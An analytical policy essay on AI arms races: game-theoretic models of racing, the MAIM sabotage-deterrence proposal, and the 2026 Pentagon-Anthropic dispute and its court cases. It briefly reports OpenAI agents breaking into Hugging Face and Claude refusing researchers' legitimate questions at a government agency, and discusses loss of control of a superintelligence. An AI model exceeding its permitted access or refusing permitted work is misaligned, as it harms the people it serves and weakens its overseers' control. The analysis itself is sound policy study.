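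Decisiveness also affects what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but if they discover they are close, each has a reason to drop precautions for a small advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous than keeping it private only when small leads matter a great deal. In one of their examples, this begins at a decisiveness of m = 6. States that exchange information about their AI to build trust could therefore make a close, decisive race more dangerous.

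Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because a state's own precautions don't protect it from the other's mistakes. These races are closer to what has happened with AI so far. For example, the harm caused by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI winning a race.

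The historical evidence for the model is suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending rose sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the race had become more decisive. But the war had also spread, so greater enmity could explain the change. Their account of the missile gap is less convincing. They write that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead, but the Soviet Union was far behind by 1961.

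### When a competitor can wait

A state can often delay using a new technology until it understands it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states that have this option. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and its level may rise over time. In each round, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows more, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, though this danger disappears once the state reaches the top level of knowledge.

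Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state slightly behind may see an immediate gamble as its best chance. If it catches up, it can build something equally powerful with less risk. A state hopelessly behind gives up. The most dangerous competitor is therefore one that is losing but still has a chance, provided it is hostile enough to care who wins.

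The option to wait explains the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that close rivals cut corners. The models therefore don't show, in general, whether widening America's lead over China would make AI safer. Export controls on chips might lead China to give up a particular race, or they might make a patient competitor desperate.

In the model, safer technology can also increase the total risk. In one example with enmity of 0.3, a state that deploys its most powerful version has just over a 20% chance of causing a disaster. At that level of risk, neither state deploys anything while one of them is ahead. If engineers reduce the chance to just under 17%, both states use their most powerful versions throughout the race, and the overall chance of a disaster rises. Larger safety improvements bring the total risk down again. Stafford and colleagues suggest that this could happen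 with autonomous weapons, which major armed forces have held back partly for fear of mistakes.

In their model, more enmity never makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues also find that enmity reduces precautions, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. This is the most consistent result in the three papers, but they are not independent tests of it. All three define enmity in much the same way, as the extra loss from a rival's victory, and Trager co-wrote two of them.

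### The case for racing

A government could accept all these warnings and still race if it thought losing would be bad enough. The usual reason is the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. A better drone or a few months' lead in hacking would not qualify.

An American Manhattan Project to build AGI, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024, would act on this fear. The Commission called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret and under military control. Katzke and Futerman note that the Commission's proposal had so far had little influence on American military or industrial policy, which aimed for a general lead in technology.

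Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose this kind of race but set out the case for it fairly. It has four premises:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is racing to build AGI, or probably will.

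The argument depends mostly on the claim that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage. Supporters expect AGI to do most kinds of work, including research, so that a country with many copies could quickly pull ahead in wealth and weapons. To dominate another nuclear power, it would also have to stop that power from retaliating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that AI might make this possible by locating nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by enabling a reliable missile defence. They distinguish this kind of advantage from one that would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure.

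Supporters of racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it would harm people. They say that safety researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. They add that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, even a small lead could soon become a large one.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government that takes the dangers seriously could still decide to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also think there is a 20% chance that, if they don't, China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, building it looks safer.

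The calculation assumes that Chinese domination is no better than human extinction and that America's choice has no effect on China's. A 10% risk of extinction is also very high. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### Could a country win the race and still lose?

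Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing dangerous. If America is about to gain the power to disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres first. China might not attack if it didn't understand what was happening, but then it would not be racing either. America could try to hide the project, but the buildings, electricity use and staff would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it thought it could still win, but in a race that close, America would have no lead to use for safety work.

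Spying creates a similar problem. America won't keep its lead for long if China can steal its research, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

A country that finished first would still have to control a system more powerful than any army. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop reliable controls, though they don't estimate how likely the country is to fail. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries, so an American project meant to protect democracy could destroy it.

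These dangers change the game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, a state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back.

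With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This supports their claim that verification needn't be perfect. But the result depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If the payoff for holding back alone is −50 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 86% sure of its rival. Supporters of racing would choose a number like that because they believe second place means subjugation. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race between two countries would end almost as badly. The two sides would then disagree about how likely a race is to end in war or loss of control, which game theory can't determine.

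Katzke and Futerman may also be too optimistic in expecting a superintelligence project's data centres to be easy to see and to distinguish from civilian ones. Companies want huge data centres for commercial models too, and these look much the same from above. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

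Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might overpower a country using today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. To gain a large enough lead, a country would have to prevent theft and sabotage, and AI companies' security was not good enough to stop the most capable states. A self-improving AI might produce a larger lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a country that lost control of its AI could not use that lead.

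If developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to study it or use it as an assistant before a more capable one arrives. This is an argument against the claim that faster progress helps safety research. Tests for dangerous behaviour are little use if a developer can't stop when a system fails them. Even perfectly obedient AI would not rule out a preventive war or stop a government from using it to oppress people.

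Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their argument by adjusting the payoffs for one state. They stress that the ranking of the payoffs matters more than their size.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
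| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows how much their conclusion depends on cooperation. In the third row, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Holding back becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint only in the last row. They may have understated their case, because they don't lower the payoff of a country that races alone, even though it also cuts corners.

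The paper doesn't address whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. It treats that certainty as unrealistic and argues that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. The evidence that China is already rushing towards superintelligence is weak, which fits this view. The view also means that cooperation has to look possible before either side commits to a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

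Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a Manhattan Project for AI and a voluntary halt. They argue that a huge government laboratory in the desert would be visible to satellites and easy to attack, and that China wouldn't wait quietly for America to finish. They think a voluntary halt would fail because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

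The claim about militaries is right for hacking, but much less so for designing pathogens. It also doesn't rule out an agreement in which each side gives up a capability it wants in order to stop the other from having it. The difficulty of checking compliance is a more serious objection.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly spoil a training run, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that something close to this already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres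 far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also call for efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and for investment in domestic chips and drones.

MAIM directly addresses the fear of being left behind, because a state that holds back can still stop a rival from racing ahead. It could also allow more time for safety research and negotiations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves further study but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous systems without giant data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target.

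Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about what happens if sabotage stops working. A state that can't break into a rival's data centre may have only missiles left, and it might fire them at a site that isn't doing what it suspects. Deterrence works only if leaders on both sides believe that crossing a certain line will bring an attack, and AI has no agreed line. But racing could also lead to nuclear war, and they don't claim to know which path is more dangerous.

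Writing before Mythos, they doubted that even powerful states could reliably do severe, targeted damage through hacking, since few cyberattacks had done so in past wars. If Senator Warner's account of Mythos's success against classified American systems is roughly right, sabotage may now be easier than they thought, at least until defenders use similar models to repair their networks. A state that relied on MAIM would need to stay ahead of those repairs, which would give its armed forces another reason to want the best hacking AI.

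## How a military customer changes competition between AI developers

In models of technology races, each competitor decides how careful to be. An armed force that wants frontier AI usually has to leave that decision to a private company, because companies train the most capable AI systems. But it can choose which company to pay, so a company can lose revenue by being cautious, even if no foreign rival reacts and no official asks a developer to skip a test.

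### How a buyer wears down a limit

Developers' usage policies limit what customers may do with their models. Suppose an army offers a developer $100 million a year and wants to use its model in a way that the developer expects to do $150 million worth of harm. If nobody else can supply a good enough model, refusing prevents the harm, and a developer that cares about other people's losses as much as its own should refuse. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the army would find another supplier. Refusing still costs the developer $100 million, but on average it prevents only $15 million of harm. A developer that looks only at consequences should accept, and so should each of its competitors, although any of them would refuse if it were the only supplier.

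If every supplier insisted on the same limit, the army would have to accept it, build its own model or find a legal way to force a company to drop it. A company may also refuse on its own because it doesn't want to take part or because its staff would object.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop supplying image recognition for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which later grew into the Maven targeting system. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. This kept Google out of military targeting, but the Pentagon continued developing Maven with other suppliers.

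### Developers loosened their policies before the Pentagon insisted

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. The policy still forbade customers to use OpenAI's models to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow work such as cybersecurity projects with the Pentagon's research agency. By December it was working with Anduril on defences against drones.

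In November 2024, Meta similarly made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama, its family of downloadable models, for US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an older Llama model. Anyone could download the models, so the ban restrained only people willing to obey it.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

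Google's explanation is the best evidence here that rivalry weakened a limit, because its executives gave rivalry as a reason. But the companies also wanted the revenue, the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and staff had less power to object. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with Israel's government. All of these policies covered how people could use a model, so the changes don't show whether any company trained its models faster or tested them less.

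### The strategy of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum issued in the name of the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including one for AI agents to help plan and carry out attacks and another to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Most of his instructions were to Pentagon officials, but they changed what those officials would want from a supplier.

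Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. In AI research it concerns whether a model pursues its developers' aims, but in office jargon it can mean agreement between departments. The first meaning fits a memo about AI better, but either way he was telling his staff to accept weaker checks in return for speed. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the seven projects deployed AI, and the public text doesn't require figures on errors or accidents. A developer that wants another month of testing is therefore asking officials to report slower deployment to their superiors.

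Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline is demanding because developers can't update a model like ordinary software. Judge Rita Lin noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Anthropic has to train a new version of Claude to replace the old one, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it before operational use. To meet the deadline, a developer has to prepare for secure military networks while it is still finishing the commercial product, and the testers have to work quickly. But the 30 days begin at public release, so a developer can take as long as it likes before then unless a rival brings out a better model first.

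In the memo, Hegseth's most direct demand on developers concerned their usage policies. He gave officials 180 days to add an "any lawful use" term to every Pentagon contract for AI services, which lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. He also rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered tests of "objectivity" that would count in purchasing decisions. A developer can accept the contract term without changing its model, but it might have to train the model differently to pass the tests.

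Finally, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute. He listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is in charge of the board and was also negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The board doesn't directly require anything of developers, but it makes "any lawful use" a bigger concession, because many of the rules on military AI are Pentagon policies rather than laws. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. There is no public evidence that the board has waived this directive. Still, a developer that accepts the law as its only limit can't count on the Pentagon's current policies staying in place.

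The memo also requires AI systems that let the Pentagon replace one supplier's component with another's without help from the main contractor. Any sensible buyer wants this, since depending on one company is expensive and risky. The requirement also makes it easier to replace a supplier that insists on conditions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established and trusted supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

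Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the Pentagon. By January 2026 they allowed it to use Claude for analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Their dispute therefore did not involve hacking, the dangerous capability that the US military most clearly wants from frontier developers.

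Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. It couldn't shut down Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, or see the Pentagon's requests to it. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. The company was defending a promise in a contract, and it would probably learn that the Pentagon had broken that promise only if someone told it.

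In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could resolve his objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until new laws were passed.

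Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's account, which the Pentagon didn't dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as too dangerous to buy from, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That act lets the government direct companies it considers essential to national defence.

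Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

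The Pentagon could put far more pressure on Anthropic than its own spending suggested, because it could tell other customers to leave. Anthropic estimated that the threatened penalty could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, much more than the contract was worth, as defence contractors and other customers with Pentagon business stopped using Claude. More than 100 business customers asked about the risks of working with the company, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

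### Two courts reach opposite conclusions

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can be a supply-chain risk** | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
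| **Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court** | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| **Position in late November 2026** | Permanent injunction in place | Designation in force; Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She particularly criticized the Pentagon's evidence. Michael had claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, and argued instead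 that a future version might contain hidden sabotage.

In her ruling, Lin confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier rather than accept Anthropic's limits, as long as it acted lawfully. A complete victory would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment for its limits, but the company could still lose the work because of them.

On 8 April the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which was hearing the Washington case, declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran.

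In September two of the three judges upheld the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that they found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and noted that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

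Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers such requests unlikely to succeed in general but gives this one a better chance than most (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

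Other developers have reason to care which court is right about the Pentagon's motive. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have kept its limits and avoided the designation by arguing for them only in private. If the appeals court is right, a company can lose access to military contracts for refusing a term, even in private. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether the same reasoning could apply to a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

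### Who took over the work

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors to choose from. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google and Elon Musk's xAI already had Pentagon contracts. By 11 September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

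It is less clear how much the limits weakened as a result. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts set limits in the same two areas where Anthropic had sought them, and also ruled out high-stakes automated decisions. If these terms are as strict as they sound, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions and accepted similar ones from OpenAI.

The wording may explain the difference. Contract language that OpenAI published soon after the deal allowed the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes. It barred the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic's limit applied whether or not government rules required human control. OpenAI said its contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei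 called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI. Outsiders can't settle the question without the full contracts.

The Pentagon also failed to replace Anthropic completely. The NSA kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking, and no other model came close to it in Booz Allen's first ranking. This suggests a developer can keep its bargaining power while it offers something the military can't get elsewhere. Anthropic had little reason to use that power to limit hacking, since its policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

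### Should a supplier set limits on lawful use?

The Pentagon argues that decisions about the use of force should be made by people voters can remove. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress can check the military by changing the law or cutting its budget, but voters can't replace Amodei. Another chief executive might use the same power to stop the military from helping an ally, or to favour a political party. Arms manufacturers don't choose targets. An army that bought models from five companies might also have to follow five different sets of rules.

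Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval.

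In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it. This is a fair distinction, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Accepting that offer would have left the government in control without a designation or a ban on doing business with contractors.

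In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said, as quoted by WFMD, that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who should set the limits. But extensive surveillance can be legal. US agencies can buy large amounts of information about Americans from commercial data brokers, and AI could combine it into detailed records of people's lives.

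The Pentagon was also inconsistent about risk. Hegseth's strategy tolerated imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, yet his department treated the possibility of Claude refusing an order as a threat to national security. Both refusals and mistakes can kill people in war. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because of the mistakes they might make, and a developer that has studied how its model fails has useful evidence about those mistakes, even if it shouldn't have the final say.

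The argument from democracy is therefore convincing about who should decide, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the Pentagon alone. Hegseth introduced "any lawful use" by memo, without a vote in Congress. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have the democratic authority that a company's policy lacks, and it would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limits by switching companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats the dispute as a matter for Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

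### Does military demand change how developers train models?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over how the military could use finished models. To show that a military customer makes developers race, we would need evidence that it changed when they trained a model, what they trained it to do or how long they tested it. For example, the Pentagon might have paid for a training run, or a developer might have released a model earlier to suit the Pentagon. There is no public evidence of either, but the Pentagon's AI contracts are heavily redacted, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

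The sums suggest that the Pentagon has little direct influence over the pace of AI development. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while OpenAI estimates that a single five-gigawatt data centre costs $100 billion, 500 times as much. A developer wouldn't start a large training run early just to win a $200 million contract. The Pentagon has more leverage when it threatens a developer with the loss of billions of dollars from other customers, but it used that threat to change contract terms, not to get a model sooner.

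There is better evidence that military customers affect how models behave. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security users, and Vincent reported that the Pentagon was beginning to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models more widely. Tuning usually means adapting a model after most of its training is done so that it answers requests the commercial version might refuse. Such tuning can remove a safeguard without changing how soon the developer trains its next model.

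The Washington ruling could extend this influence. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company can't alter the model after delivery. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training can make a company a supply-chain risk, developers that want military work have a reason to train their models to refuse less. Companies that sell to both civilians and the military could avoid some of this pressure by building separate versions, but Anthropic did this and the court still upheld the designation.

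The dispute may also have made people in the industry less willing to argue for caution. Thirty-eight people who work on AI told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google still filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

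On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he wanted time to improve safeguards and protect the model from theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He might extend the delay if progress was too slow. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI*, notes that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Anthropic put its own lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay could use up a substantial part of that lead.

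Anthropic had already lost most of its Pentagon work, so it had less military business to lose by slowing down. But OpenAI also paused training in 2026 while it had Pentagon contracts, even though Trump administration officials rejected calls to slow development. Two companies are too few to measure the Pentagon's influence, and either might have stopped for longer without a military customer. Their decisions do show that a developer can slow down even while it sells to the Pentagon.

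## How much of the race is due to the military

If every armed force and intelligence agency lost interest in AI, developers would still want to sell better models to banks, hospitals and software companies, and each would still worry that a competitor might do so first. How much the race would slow depends on how much the military pays for and on what other help governments give developers for the sake of military strength, though the spending is easier to measure than the other help.

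### What the military pays for

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each, or $800 million in total, which is about a tenth of 1% of that planned spending.

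This comparison is rough because some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI, intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret, and the Pentagon has signed newer agreements. In May 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon had just reached deals with virtually all the leading American developers to put their models on classified systems, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. But even 20 times as much military money would be only about 2% of the $725 billion. At the same hearing Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued against trying to outspend frontier developers, noting that they had raised over $120 billion in 2025.

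A much larger military sum came up in the Senate that month. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Joni Ernst on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million to about $55 billion in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

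Nearly all of this appears to be for drones. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $53.6 billion in the administration's request for expanding drone production, which would be about 97% of the group's total. Most drones use narrow software, so a new factory for motors and airframes doesn't give frontier developers a reason to train bigger models.

By mid-November Congress hadn't approved the money either. The administration wanted to provide most of it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some kinds of spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this "risky and uncoordinated" and put $1 billion for the group in its own bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* included an additional $3 billion.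 Both are large increases on $225 million, but a very small fraction of the request. After Democrats did well in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described no clear path for either the ordinary defence budget or the reconciliation package, and a growing risk that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on stopgap funding.

In the same package, the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which would matter more to frontier AI than the drones. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal, which would pay for secure data centres, supercomputers and AI chips. The full $46 billion would be 230 times the ceiling of one developer's 2025 agreement, and about 6% of what the four technology companies planned to spend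 in 2026. The Pentagon, a small customer for AI models, would also become a large builder of AI computing power. But the funding depended on the same uncertain legislation as the drones.

### Help that costs the Pentagon little

A government can speed up AI development without buying any AI. For example, if faster permits let the four technology companies finish a tenth of their 2026 construction a year early, that would bring forward $72.5 billion of investment, more than the entire drone request, at almost no public expense.

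Land and electricity connections can help in the same way. Conservative Free Press, a partisan website whose account should be read with some caution, reports in *AI Fortresses Rising Inside U.S. Bases* that the Army and Air Force are offering companies 50-year leases on military land for AI data centres. The Carlyle Group, an investment firm, would build one on nearly 1,400 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. The Army would receive a share of the computing power as rent, and Carlyle could sell the rest to anyone. Such a lease adds to the computing power available for commercial AI but would barely show up in a comparison of budgets.

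Governments also decide which rules developers face. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (AP, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026). He did sign an order on 2 June, so the worry about China delayed oversight but did not prevent all of it. In September the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

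Export rules are a less clear example. Michael told senators that America had to stay ahead on "chips, power, innovation and capital formation" to keep its six-to-12-month lead over China. He then defended selling older Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, arguing that this would keep them dependent on American technology and discourage them from building their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin said she couldn't understand the decision, given how much depended on winning.

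The government also gives developers a reason to hurry. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Michael goes further by listing nearly everything a developer wants, including easy access to investors' money, as a condition of national security.

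It is hard to say how much of this help is due to the military. Governments also compete for data centres and chip factories to create jobs and growth, and Trump didn't mention the armed forces when he explained why he had dropped the order. Without a military rival, the US government would probably still support its AI industry, but it would find it harder to convince local residents that a data centre was urgent, or Congress that a safety rule could wait. Military interest therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the political help than of the money, though nobody has measured it.

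### Armed forces as a brake

Armed forces are often slow to adopt AI. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes eight bottlenecks that delay adoption, using autonomous drones as his example. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces and the defence industry. He argues that decades of superiority have left the US military with fixed habits, slow bureaucracy and an industrial base that can't yet make large numbers of drones without Chinese parts. Most of the AI the military uses is narrow tools that help people process data, and its drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

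Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer, but its contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. These obstacles may matter less now, since Stanley told Congress in May that his office had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as six days.

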